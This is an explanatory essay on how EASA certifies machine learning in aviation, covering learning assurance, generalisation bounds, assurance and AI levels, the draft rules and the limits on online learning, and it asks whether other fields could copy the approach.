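# EASA's machine-learning certification as a model for safety-critical AI assurance

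## How EASA proposes to approve machine learning in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is the EU body that certifies aircraft and aviation equipment. Certification is a regulator's formal finding, made before a product enters service, that it meets the applicable safety requirements. Since 2018 EASA has been working out how to make that finding for machine learning, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data. It publishes concept papers, which are non-binding guidance, to show applicants what to expect. The latest finished paper, Issue 02, dates from March 2024. EASA published its first draft rules on machine learning, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, in November 2025, and put a Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper out for comment in June 2026. EASA is building on aviation's older methods for conventional software, which remain in force.

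### Where conventional approval breaks down

Aviation regulators approve conventional software through development assurance, a planned series of steps to show that engineers implemented and verified every requirement. Engineers start from what the aircraft must do, break that down into requirements for each system and piece of software, and link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. The links run both ways, so they also expose code that no requirement justifies.

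A trained neural network has no such links. An engineer can require a network to find the runway in a camera image, but the network does this with a very large number of numerical weights that a training algorithm adjusted until the outputs were correct on example images. Nobody can identify which weights implement the requirement. The program that runs the weights is ordinary code, but engineers could trace all of it and still not know whether the network will find the runway. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) adds that such systems may be sensitive to model updates and to changes in operating context or data quality.

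EASA proposes learning assurance, which extends development assurance to trained models. In an early draft quoted by Aviation Today (2021), EASA reasoned that assurance should shift towards the correctness and representativeness of the data and towards the learning itself. In Issue 02, EASA defines learning assurance as planned actions to show that developers found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the model meets its requirements, is robust and generalises. Generalisation is how well a trained model performs on data not used to train it. Most of the difficulty is in generalisation, because an aircraft will always meet views of a runway that nobody photographed.

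EASA tried the idea out on a visual landing system that Daedalean, a Swiss avionics company, had built for small aircraft. In daylight and good visibility, a camera on the nose films the ground ahead, a neural network locates the runway in each image, and conventional software uses the result to calculate the aircraft's position relative to the runway. The pilot sees how far the aircraft is off the correct approach path, much as with a radio-based instrument landing system. EASA and Daedalean reported on the system in 2020, and the US Federal Aviation Administration reported on flight tests in 2022. EASA uses both reports in Issue 02 to go through its demands one by one.

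### Building blocks and levels

EASA sets out those demands as numbered objectives, each stating one thing that an applicant must show, and sorts them into four building blocks. The first is trustworthiness analysis, which every applicant must do in full. It involves describing the system and its users, then assessing safety, information security and ethics. The second, AI assurance, covers learning assurance, explanations for engineers and investigators, and the recording of data in service. The third, human factors, concerns the people who operate the system. Because of this block, the landing system's display shows an enlarged view of the runway with the corners the network detected, so a pilot can see at a glance if the corners are in the wrong place. The last block, safety risk mitigation, deals with the risk that remains when an applicant cannot fully meet the objectives in the other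 blocks, and may call for an extra layer of protection. EASA judged that the landing system needed none.

The newest wording differs somewhat. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, calls the third block "human-centred design" and ties the fourth to advanced automation that runs with little or no direct human oversight. EASA's paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities groups the material under assurance, explainability, human oversight and ethics. This looks more like a way to present the material to other regulators than a new structure. Applicants still work from the objectives.

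How much an applicant has to show depends on two scales. The assurance level reflects how bad a failure would be. For aircraft it runs from A (catastrophic) to E (no safety effect), and air traffic management has a similar scale. The AI level reflects how much authority the AI holds. At Level 1, a person makes every decision and carries out every action. Level 1A systems supply or analyse information, as the landing system does, while a Level 1B system might pick a radio frequency out of a controller's speech and suggest it to the pilot. At Level 2, the system can choose and carry out actions while a person oversees it and can override it at any time. Boeing's experimental auto-taxi system, which drives an airliner along a route the crew has confirmed, is Level 2A because the division of tasks is fixed in advance. At Level 2B, the person and the system can reassign tasks as they go. Level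 3 systems have full authority, with a person watching remotely (3A) or nobody involved (3B). EASA's 2026 wording adds a Level 0, absent from Issue 02, for systems that process information in the background without direct contact with a user or any link to a decision.

A system with a low AI level can still need a high assurance level. The landing system only advises the pilot, yet EASA found that it could contribute to failures up to "hazardous", the second most severe class. That class normally requires assurance level B, which is above the ceiling EASA set in Issue 02 for parts that contain machine learning.

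EASA may also loosen its rules for assigning assurance levels. In Issue 02, it ruled out any reduction for parts that contain machine learning. According to mefby, Proposed Issue 03 would allow a one-level reduction for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures or take the level below a set floor, and an EASA board would have to agree to it.

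### The W-shaped process

Engineers draw conventional development assurance as a V, with requirements running down the left side, from the aircraft to the code, and verification running back up the right. For machine learning, EASA turns the V into a W. The first half of the W covers data and training and ends with a verified trained model. The second half covers converting that model to run on aircraft hardware and ends with another verification. The parts of the system that contain no machine learning still follow an ordinary V in parallel.

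The applicant starts with a plan and a set of requirements, including the conditions in which the model should work. EASA wants these conditions defined at two levels of detail: an operational domain for the whole system, and a more detailed operational design domain for the part that contains the model, with a range for each parameter and any dependencies between parameters. The second domain can be narrower, for instance limited to better weather, if the model does not perform well enough across the full range. According to mefby, EASA now calls the two domains a "proxy" for the missing trace from requirement to code. The applicant can no longer show which rule produced an output, but can show that the output arose within declared conditions. This is a weaker assurance than a trace because a model can be wrong within those conditions, and much of the rest of the W-shaped process is about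 measuring the model's error.

The landing system's inputs are colour images of 512 by 512 pixels from one specific camera. The main parameters are altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather, plus brightness and contrast for the camera. The two reports do not include a complete set of requirements, which EASA notes would be a central part of a real assessment.

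In the next step, data management, the applicant collects data that match the operational design domain, labels and cleans them, and divides them into a training set, a validation set for comparing candidate models during development, and a test set for the final check. The applicant must also show that the data are complete and representative, though EASA acknowledges that its methods for doing so are limited. One method it suggests is to divide the space of conditions into cells and count the data points in each. Even with only five bands for each of the landing system's eight parameters, there are 390,625 cells, and none of the parameters describes the scenery behind the runway. EASA concludes that completeness must be assessed case by case, using several methods and, in most cases, considerable expert judgement.

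Daedalean's labellers marked the four corners of the runway in every image, and reviewers checked the labels by hand and with a standard sampling method from quality control. Several independent people worked on labelling and validation, to keep one person's habits out of the data. The developers took runways and landings into account when splitting the data, so that the validation and test sets would include runways the network had not trained on. A separate group created the test set, which the developers could not access.

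Before training, the applicant fixes the type of model, the error measures and the acceptable results, and confirms that the model will not go on learning in service. The applicant must also provide what EASA calls quantifiable generalisation bounds. Let E_in be the model's error on its training data and E_out the error to expect in operation. The generalisation gap is the difference between them:

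G = |E_out − E_in|

A bound is a statement that the gap stays below some tolerance ε with high probability:

P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. The classic version, which EASA gives as an example, depends on the number of training examples N and on the "VC dimension" d, a measure of how complex a pattern the family of models can fit:

G < √[(d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N]

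More data tighten the bound, while a more complex model loosens it. Neural networks are a problem because their d is so large. With d at one million and N at 100 million images, the formula gives about 0.23, so a network with a 1% error rate in training could have a 24% error rate in flight. EASA concedes that for large models such bounds are often too loose to use without an unreasonable amount of data. For now, an applicant can derive a bound from performance on the test set, which removes model complexity from the formula but requires a large test set as well as the training data. Daedalean combined the two approaches. It also had to address errors that could build up during a landing, which is a long sequence of similar images. Conventional filtering software limits this build-up by combining the successive position estimates.

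Few of the objectives concern training itself. The applicant records the results and shows that the process is reproducible. Daedalean trained its network repeatedly on varied subsets of the data to show that performance stayed similar and did not depend on a small part of the training set.

Developers then verify the trained model on the test set. If it falls short, they go back to the data or the training settings, and they may need a new test set, because one that has guided a correction is no longer independent. Besides average performance, the applicant must show that small changes in the training data do not produce a very different model, that sensor noise does not distort the output, and that the model copes with adverse conditions such as fog, with inputs from outside its domain and with inputs designed to mislead it. EASA considers formal methods, which prove properties mathematically,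 promising for this last group, but at present they work only near particular inputs.

The landing system's network was tested separately on runways it had seen in training and on runways it had not. Analysts also mapped which parts of an image most influenced the output, which can reveal whether the network relies on an object beside the runway or on markings unique to one airport. Another analysis measured how far an error by the network would shift the final position estimate. In operation, the system disables its guidance when it detects an unfamiliar kind of image or estimates that its uncertainty is high.

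The second dip of the W begins with implementation, in which engineers convert the trained model into an "inference model", a fixed version that runs on the aircraft's computer. Conventional development assurance applies again to the software and hardware around it. However, EASA's existing hardware guidance does not account for some features of graphics processors, the chips on which neural networks usually run. Engineers then verify the inference model with the same test set, explain any difference from the trained model's results, and repeat the checks on noise and adverse conditions. Finally, they test it on the target computer, and again with the real sensors connected.

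The Daedalean case offers a plan for this half of the process but little evidence. The flight tests ran on uncertified off-the-shelf hardware for lack of time, and EASA describes the later checks only as things a real project would do. EASA presents its use cases as trials of whether the objectives are practical, and does not claim that any of them meets all the objectives.

The last step in the W is what EASA calls "verification of verification". The applicant confirms that the declared conditions were the right ones, that the test set covers them, and that the tests cover every requirement. Performance tests must cover all pairs of parameters. For eight parameters with five bands each, that would mean covering 700 pairs of bands instead of 390,625 combinations of all eight. This is manageable, but the tests could miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. Quality assurance runs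 alongside the whole process, with some independence from the developers. In the landing project, nobody labelled the test set until the test phase began, which helped to show that the developers had not used it.

### From concept papers to law

The building blocks date from Roadmap 1.0, which EASA (2020) published in February 2020. Issue 01 of the concept paper followed in December 2021 and covered only Level 1. Roadmap 2.0 was published in May 2023. AIN's *EASA Updates Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2023) reported its plan to regulate in two steps, first with common rules for all of aviation and then with rules for each domain. Issue 02 extended the guidance to Level 2 in March 2024. EASA took the first regulatory step with NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. Proposed Issue 03, of 3 June 2026, adds Level 3 and further AI techniques, and EASA (2026) describes it as the final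 concept paper planned under the current roadmap.

None of these documents is binding in itself, but EASA can make their content binding on an individual applicant through special conditions. These are extra requirements for one product with a novel feature that the existing rules do not cover. EASA wrote in Roadmap 2.0 that it was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects this way.

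The pressure to write general rules comes partly from the EU AI Act, in force since August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, covering areas such as risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and robustness. These requirements apply to AI in certified aircraft only indirectly, through Article 108. It amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main aviation safety law, so that the European Commission must take the requirements into account when it adopts further aviation rules on AI safety components. Manufacturers will therefore meet the Act's requirements as written into aviation rules. EASA described the same route in September 2026 without mentioning any change from that year's amendments to the Act, which is indirect evidence that the route still stands.

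NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first attempt to carry this out. It proposes what EASA calls detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, in response to Chapter III, Section 2, and covers Levels 1 and 2. The proposal is still a draft. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses.

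EASA had planned a second proposal for 2026 to write the general framework into the regulations for each aviation domain, but it had not appeared by the time of Ryan's report. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking, lists seventeen regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, from airworthiness and air traffic management to drones and ground handling. Until those amendments exist, the rules for each domain will not require anyone to meet the general standard in NPA 2025-07, even if that standard is finished. The terms of reference base the work on Issue 02, so the newer material in Proposed Issue 03, including Level 3, is further from becoming law.

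## The case for copying it: objectives that can be checked

In Issue 02, EASA turns general requirements, such as robustness and representative training data, into about 130 numbered objectives, whereas many statements of AI principles leave developers to decide what those terms require. For many of the objectives, EASA also lists "anticipated means of compliance", the kinds of evidence it expects to accept. An inspector can pick an objective, ask for the evidence and find it missing or inadequate.

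In its paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA argues that AI systems should come into use "with evidence proportionate to their safety and operational impact". The paper offers "practical reference points, common terminology and oversight questions". The questions include what the system should not be used for, how developers selected and labelled the data, and how anyone will notice if performance declines after deployment. Few are specific to aviation, and a medical regulator could put most of them to the maker of a diagnostic system with little rewording. EASA adds that no regulatory model should be "copied unchanged", and that other authorities would gain more from common questions and expectations about evidence than from a single set of rules.

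### What an applicant has to show

How far an inspector can check the objectives depends on the available methods, which EASA knew were incomplete. The EU's Horizon Europe programme therefore paid for a two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to look for better ones. Airbus Protect, the French measurement and testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried it out. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues summarised the results in *MLEAP* in May 2024. The team worked on three aviation tasks. The first was transcribing air traffic controllers' spoken instructions, with a target word error rate of 10% regardless of accent or noise. The second was finding dents and lightning damage on aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%. The third was collision avoidance for drones, in which a neural network has to reproduce large lookup tables.

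To show that its data are representative, the applicant writes down requirements for the data under objective DA-04 and verifies the data against them under DM-07. EASA treats a data set as representative if its contents are sampled independently from the right distribution of possible inputs. For simple parameters such as altitude or image brightness, it suggests standard statistical tests such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. An applicant could use it to compare the altitudes in a set of runway images with those expected on real approaches. EASA wants applicants to set the requirements for such a test before choosing it, so that they cannot pick whichever one makes the data look best.

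Passing the test is still limited evidence. A small data set passes easily because the test detects only differences too large to be due to chance. A set of images can also match real approaches in altitude, brightness and time of day without including any runways in front of snow-covered hills. EASA accepts that nobody can specify every possible background. For images, it suggests a function that estimates the probability that a data set comes from the intended conditions. The applicant must show that the function gives a high probability for data from those conditions and a low one for other data. This does not require labelled images, but the applicant can check the function only against the kinds of outside data that somebody thought to collect.

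Someone also has to decide what the right distribution is, because EASA's definition does not specify it. If one landing in twenty takes place in haze, the developers could include haze in one image in twenty, or in more because haze is harder for the network.

Galibert and colleagues found more than fifteen factors that affect whether data are complete and representative. They reviewed over 80 references and tested the methods that looked applicable, first on small practice data sets, then on larger familiar ones and finally on the aviation tasks. They rejected few methods outright, but none could isolate even a subset of the factors, and all gave "fuzzy" information that experts had to interpret. The experiments on speech data produced nothing useful. The team recommends combining methods, using the operational design domain to specify the data in advance and the trained model's behaviour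 to find gaps afterwards. An inspector can therefore check that an applicant analysed its data seriously, but experts must still judge whether the data are representative.

Generalisation looks more promising, because the bound that LM-04 requires is a number, and under LM-14 the applicant must verify it on the test data. It also passes the measured performance on to the safety assessment. The classic bound is too loose for large networks, which leaves the bound from the test set. A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, shows what that takes. Suppose each of n test images counts as either right or wrong. If E_test is the error rate on those images and E_out the error rate in operation, then

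P(E_out − E_test > ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

To be 99% confident that the error in operation is no more than one percentage point above the measured error, an applicant needs about 23,000 labelled images. Reducing that margin to a tenth of a percentage point takes 2.3 million images, which is a lot to label but far fewer than the classic formula would require for a large network.

The inequality holds only if the images are independent draws from the conditions the aircraft will meet. A thousand frames from one landing show much the same scene, so they provide far less information than a thousand independent images. If the test set leaves out wet runways, the bound applies only to dry ones. EASA therefore requires applicants to assess how representative the data is before deriving bounds, and the uncertainty in that assessment carries over into LM-04. EASA does not set a maximum for ε. Acceptable values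 depend on the use, and the applicant proposes and documents them.

An applicant could also meet LM-04 with a number that means little. Galibert and colleagues warn that some published measures of generalisation, calculated from the size of a network's weights, correlate negatively with how well networks generalise, so a developer who relied on one could choose the worse model. They also list more ordinary mistakes, such as splitting the data badly or using an unsuitable error measure. Inspectors therefore need to know the field well enough to question the number, and a regulator that copies the objective will need to hire people who do.

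The applicant sets robustness measures and acceptable levels before training. As evidence, it then documents tests with small disturbances across the whole operational design domain (LM-12) and with adverse, out-of-domain and deliberately misleading inputs (LM-13). EASA suggests using optimisation software to search for misleading inputs and then retraining the model with them.

Each test gives a clear result, but it is hard to say when a developer has done enough testing. Even a mathematical proof covers only slight changes to one image. Galibert and colleagues distinguish disturbances at several levels, including pixels, objects, scenes and whole scenarios, which at least helps an inspector see what is missing from a list of tests. A developer could run thousands of tests with pixel noise and none with an unusual sequence of events, such as a cloud shadow crossing the runway just as the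 aircraft turns towards it.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) criticises EASA for setting high-level objectives without guidance on the tools and methods for meeting them. EASA does name some methods, as the examples above show, but it seldom says how much evidence from them is enough.

### Matching the evidence to the risk

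The other attraction of EASA's approach is that the demands grow with the risk. For each objective, EASA specifies the assurance levels at which the applicant must meet it, must meet it with independent involvement, or may choose whether to meet it. Some objectives apply only from a certain AI level upwards. EASA also expects to relax some requirements for less critical systems, for instance by tolerating a limited overlap between training and test data. In its 2026 paper, EASA applies the same reasoning to AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need approval. A regulator in another field could borrow this principle, but it would first need an agreed scale of failure severity, which aviation already had.

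EASA refuses applications at the highest assurance levels rather than asking for more evidence. Under Issue 02, it will initially not accept aircraft parts at assurance level A or B that contain a model trained by supervised learning, meaning learning from labelled examples. For unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data, it will accept only level D. Air traffic management has similar limits. EASA set these limits because there is little operating experience with its guidance, and because there is not yet an accepted way to show compliance with some of the most difficult objectives at the highest levels. Generalisation bounds are a particular problem for unsupervised learning. EASA plans to revisit the limits as experience grows.

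Designers of conventional systems can sometimes develop a component to a lower assurance level if an independent component compensates for its failures. Issue 02 bans such reductions for machine learning, so a manufacturer cannot put a neural network into a highly critical function simply by adding a conventional backup and assigning the network a lower level.

The one-level reduction in Proposed Issue 03 would relax this rule for systems with what EASA, according to mefby, calls a "net safety benefit". Certification has traditionally considered only the harm a system could do by failing, not the accidents it might prevent. If a landing aid prevents ten accidents for each one it causes, refusing to certify it leads to more deaths. The text is not final, since EASA was taking comments on it until 12 August 2026.

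The change could matter for a system like Daedalean's, whose possible "hazardous" failures normally call for level B. A one-level reduction would bring it to level C, the highest that Issue 02 allows for supervised learning. However, the applicant would have to demonstrate the benefit, which depends partly on how often the system fails in rare conditions, where the evidence is weakest. A pilot study might find many landings that the system improved and no accidents that it caused, but only because the study was too short for one to happen.

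### Why hours of testing are not enough

Some arithmetic shows how long such a study would have to be. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To show with 99% confidence that the rate is below λ, a tester needs enough failure-free hours to bring that chance down to 1%:

T = ln(100) / λ ≈ 4.6 / λ

The table applies this to the maximum failure rates that regulators commonly use for large aeroplanes. The last column assumes a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year with the system switched on throughout.

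| Severity of failure | Maximum rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 | 8 weeks |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 46 million | 15 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion | 1,500 years |

These figures are optimistic. A landing aid works for only a few minutes of each flight, so it builds up hours much more slowly than the aircraft does. A single failure during testing raises the requirement for the major class from 460,000 hours to about 660,000. If the developer retrains the model, the earlier hours no longer count in full, because they were logged on a different model. Testing can provide much of the evidence needed at the lower levels, but it cannot establish the rates required for the most severe failures before a system enters service. EASA's ceiling between levels C and B falls roughly where direct testing stops being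 practical, although EASA justifies it by the lack of experience and methods rather than by this calculation.

Conventional software has the same problem, so regulators rely on development assurance rather than asking developers to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ by testing. One objection is that a good process does not prove that a product is safe. A developer could meet every one of EASA's objectives and still produce a network that misreads wet runways at dusk. EASA itself warns that following its guidance is no "warranty of fitness to obtain a final EASA approval".

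EASA's objectives go beyond process. The applicant must measure the model's performance and use the results in the safety assessment, and the system must monitor whether its inputs and outputs stay within set limits. If the evidence leaves too much risk, the applicant must add another layer of protection. Before the system enters service, the applicant must also set targets and thresholds for checking whether the design assumptions hold in operation. Once it is in service, the organisation must collect data, look for signs that safety margins are shrinking and correct any problems it finds. These measures help with the wet runway if someone notices the errors before they cause an accident.

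Defenders can also point out that development assurance never proved conventional software safe either, yet airliners have flown with such software for decades with very few accidents. This is a good argument for development assurance but a weaker one for learning assurance, which has no comparable record and lacks the link from requirement to code that made the older method persuasive. An assurance case, in which the developer argues from evidence that the system is safe, would address the objection more directly than a list of objectives. For now, EASA responds by keeping machine learning out of the functions where an undetected error would do the most harm. A regulator that copied the objectives without this limit would lose the protection against their weaknesses.

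### The unfinished standard and the record so far

EASA is relying on industry for much of the missing detail. Since 2019, a joint committee of EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and its American counterpart SAE International has been writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft and ground equipment (EUROCAE's ED-324, SAE's ARP6983). In Issue 02, EASA cites this work as a source for its means of compliance and expects industry standards to guide how applicants define the parameters of an operational design domain.

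The standard is late. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation at a US Federal Aviation Administration meeting, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In late October 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. The same page gives mid-2027 as the target for reports with supporting information, worked examples and an analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Anyone copying EASA's method in 2026 would therefore have its objectives but not the full guidance on how to meet them.

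EASA considers its existing safety requirements for aircraft systems still valid for AI, as long as new means of compliance fill the gaps. It expects systems up to Level 2A to need no change to the certification rules. A manufacturer could therefore seek approval for a modest system through special conditions, even without a standard.

Published evidence of such approvals is thin. In February 2026, Werner and colleagues wrote that aviation did not yet have a certification process for AI-based systems. In September, EASA described AI as "already being explored" in areas such as assistance to aircrew and controllers. It listed guidance, draft rules and research, but did not name an approved machine-learning function. The paper was a short overview for other regulators, so the omission does not prove that none exists. Ryan reported that EASA had chosen ten finalists from 50 entries for a competition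 at its AI conference that month, including a cockpit system that helps crews to compare options, but did not report that EASA had approved any of them.

This is partly because of the order in which EASA has worked. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer contrast Europe's route, which starts with standards, with the American one, which starts with particular applications. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, all of which would have to satisfy both regulators. Starting with standards gives other fields a detailed set of objectives to borrow early, but before a series of approved systems has shown which objectives catch dangerous errors and which mainly produce paperwork.

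## The objection that it omits online learning and general-purpose models

EASA's method suits a model that stays fixed after approval and performs a narrow task. Inspectors can then rely on tests of the same model that will fly, and the applicant can declare the conditions of use and collect evidence across them. Many of the AI systems that now cause most concern lack one or both properties. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many tasks that its developer never specified. Other systems use online learning, so they keep changing after approval. If the method can't handle either kind of system, it solves only the easier part of the problem.

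In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of critical software, argued that without a defined operating envelope, general-purpose models have too many possible uses, and so too many risks, for anyone to assess their safety. She was criticising how developers assess these models, not EASA, and she proposed defining an operational design domain for each use. Her argument therefore supports EASA's method, but it also shows why developers of general-purpose models would struggle to follow it.

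Work on collision avoidance shows how strong the evidence can be for a fixed model with a narrow task. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) studied two simplified systems that tell a pilot how to avoid another aircraft. A large table holds the right advice for every combination of distance, angle and other inputs on a grid. The raw tables for the real system need hundreds of gigabytes, while a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. The researchers therefore trained small neural networks to reproduce the simplified tables, tested them on every entry, and stored the entries the networks got wrong in a second, smaller table. The system checks this smaller table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. The best designs reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and the smaller table corrected the rest.

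The guarantee covers only the points on the grid, not the values between them, and the full-size tables are up to 10,000 times larger than the ones in the study. Even so, few neural networks come with evidence this good. That evidence depends entirely on the network staying fixed and on having a complete list of right answers to check it against. Any retraining would change which entries the network gets wrong, so the small table would no longer match it. Nobody has such a list for the questions that people put to a language model.

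### What each document covers

EASA limits its guidance in Issue 02 to machine learning. It classes large language models as "hybrid AI", which keeps them out of Issue 02 and leaves them for later. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of EASA slides by Waller, defines hybrid AI as a mix of machine learning and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicit facts and rules. The classification is odd, since a language model is usually a deep neural network and could count as ordinary machine learning.

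The draft rules have a similar scope. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that NPA 2025-07 covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA will later extend the framework to reinforcement learning and to knowledge-based, hybrid and generative AI. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone-training site, reports that the draft explicitly excludes online learning, as well as hybrid AI with a high safety impact. The second exclusion seems to allow hybrid systems with a low impact, which is hard to reconcile with EASA's plan to add hybrid AI later.

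EASA announced that the proposed Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3, and mefby reports that it also adds large language models.

| | Issue 02 (2024) | NPA 2025-07 (2025) | Proposed Issue 03 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Unsupervised learning | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Reinforcement learning | Left for later | Left for later | Covered |
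| Symbolic AI | Left for later | Left for later | Covered |
| Large language models | Left for later | Left for later | Covered, with conditions |
| Online learning | Excluded | Excluded | Not among the announced additions |
| Level 3 | Left for later | Not covered | Covered |

The objection therefore applies more to the draft rules than to the newest concept paper, except on online learning, which EASA probably still excludes. EASA did not mention online learning when it announced Proposed Issue 03. In September 2026 it named reinforcement learning, language models and symbolic AI as emerging technologies for discussion, but not online learning.

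Even the techniques that Proposed Issue 03 adds are still some way from approval. Ryan reported that, at its September conference, EASA scheduled the sessions on language models and reinforcement learning as research.

EASA's caution has already influenced what companies build. In Issue 02, EASA observes that aviation's safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards symbolic AI. An investigator can at least list the facts and rules behind a symbolic system's conclusion. According to mefby, Proposed Issue 03 creates a separate form of assurance for these systems, focused on whether the knowledge base is correct and complete.

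### Reinforcement learning and Level 3

In both reinforcement learning and online learning, a model learns from experience, but reinforcement learning can end before the model enters service. A developer can train a collision-avoidance model by trial and error on millions of simulated encounters, end the training, and submit the fixed model for approval. Like the landing system's network, that model will not change in service. If it goes on learning from real encounters, it is also an online learning system.

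Reinforcement learning needs different evidence from supervised learning, even when it takes place before approval. Developers can examine a supervised-learning data set before training begins, but in reinforcement learning the model's own actions determine which situations it encounters next, so the training data change as the model improves. According to mefby, Proposed Issue 03 addresses this by calling for training scenarios, as well as data, to be correct, complete and representative.

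The developer also has to choose the reward, and a model trained on a poorly chosen one can behave badly even when it scores well. If the reward penalises unnecessary alerts too heavily, for example, the model may learn to give no warning in encounters that are close but usually end safely.

Testing is easier in one respect. Reducing the statistical margin to a tenth of a percentage point again takes about 2.3 million independent cases, but a computer may be able to simulate that many encounters quite cheaply. The trouble is that the result applies to the simulator. If p_test is the measured failure rate, ε the statistical margin and s the amount by which the simulator understates failures in real traffic, then with high probability

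p_real ≤ p_test + ε + s

More simulation reduces ε but not s. To estimate s, the developer needs the real-flight evidence that simulation was supposed to replace.

Level 3 concerns authority, not how a model learns, so a fixed model with one narrow task could be Level 3. The difficulty is that EASA's guidance for lower levels relies on a person who can step in. mefby describes two replacements in Proposed Issue 03. With remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. With delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" does the monitoring instead of a person. Both are meant to satisfy the EU AI Act's human oversight requirement (Article 14).

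Remote oversight protects against the failures that the system detects, but a network that is wrong with high confidence will not alert the remote operator. An independent oversight system could catch some of those errors. If it is conventional software, it can check only what engineers can write down as rules, such as a minimum distance from other aircraft. If it contains machine learning, someone must assure that model too, and show that it does not fail in the same conditions as the first one. It is also debatable whether software that stands in for a person counts as *human* oversight.

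### Why a model that keeps learning undoes its evidence

If the landing system's network adjusted its weights after every landing, then after the first flight the test results in its approval would describe a network no longer on the aircraft. The new network might be better, but nobody would have shown that it was.

A simple inequality shows how much an update can put in doubt. Let D be the share of inputs on which the old and new models give different results. Wherever the new model is wrong, either the old model was wrong too or the two models differ, so

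E_new ≤ E_old + D

If the old model had a 1% error rate and the update changed 1% of its results, the new error rate is at most 2%. But if 1% of landings are on wet runways, the update could still have ruined the system's performance on all of them. This might happen after a long dry season, because neural networks tend to lose abilities that their recent training does not exercise. A developer can estimate the share of changed results without labels by running both models on the same images, but has to do it before the new model takes over.

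Frequent retesting needs less data than one might expect. To test K versions of a model on the same images, and be confident about all of them at once, a developer needs

n = ln(K/δ) / (2ε²)

images, where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong about any version. For one version, with ε at one percentage point and δ at 1%, this is the 23,000 images calculated earlier. For 365 daily versions it is about 53,000. The formula assumes that nobody uses the test results to guide the next update, which would be hard to ensure in practice.

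So statistics alone do not rule out regular updates. The rest of the evidence is a larger problem, because it takes people and time to check the effects of noise and adverse conditions, test the model on the aircraft's own computer, and have experts judge whether the data are representative. If 1,000 aircraft each learned separately and updated once a day, there would be 1,000 new models to assess every day. These models would also differ from one another, whereas aviation regulators approve a design on the understanding that every aircraft of the type conforms to it. Pilots who moved between aircraft might find that the same aid behaved differently, and investigators would have to establish which version was running at the time of an accident.

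Online learning also creates security problems. Someone who influences what the system encounters, for instance by placing misleading markings near a runway, may be able to teach it an error that lasts after the markings are gone.

A fixed model cannot adapt when airports repaint runways and replace lights, or when manufacturers change cameras. The manufacturer can then collect images from the whole fleet, retrain the model on the ground and release a new fixed version. This avoids online learning, and aviation already has procedures for such changes to an approved design. The drawback is that the operator has to keep using the old model or switch it off until the new one is ready.

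EASA is stricter on online learning than the EU AI Act requires. Article 15 of the Act, which aviation rules must take into account, allows for high-risk systems that continue to learn in service and requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. EASA could have written aviation rules for such systems, but has so far chosen to exclude them.

### How two American regulators handle change

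The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI from "learning" AI in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). Learned AI finishes training before it enters service, so a regulator can assess each version as a fixed product. Learning AI keeps changing in operation, so its assurance would have to continue in operation too. This distinction matches EASA's line between offline and online learning and usefully separates the two problems, but it does not provide a method for approving learning AI. EASA is in much the same position, though the two regulators have taken different routes to certification.

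The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has gone further with predetermined change control plans. Its guidance, finalised in December 2024, asks a manufacturer to describe the planned changes, provide a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol. A change outside the plan may need a fresh review.

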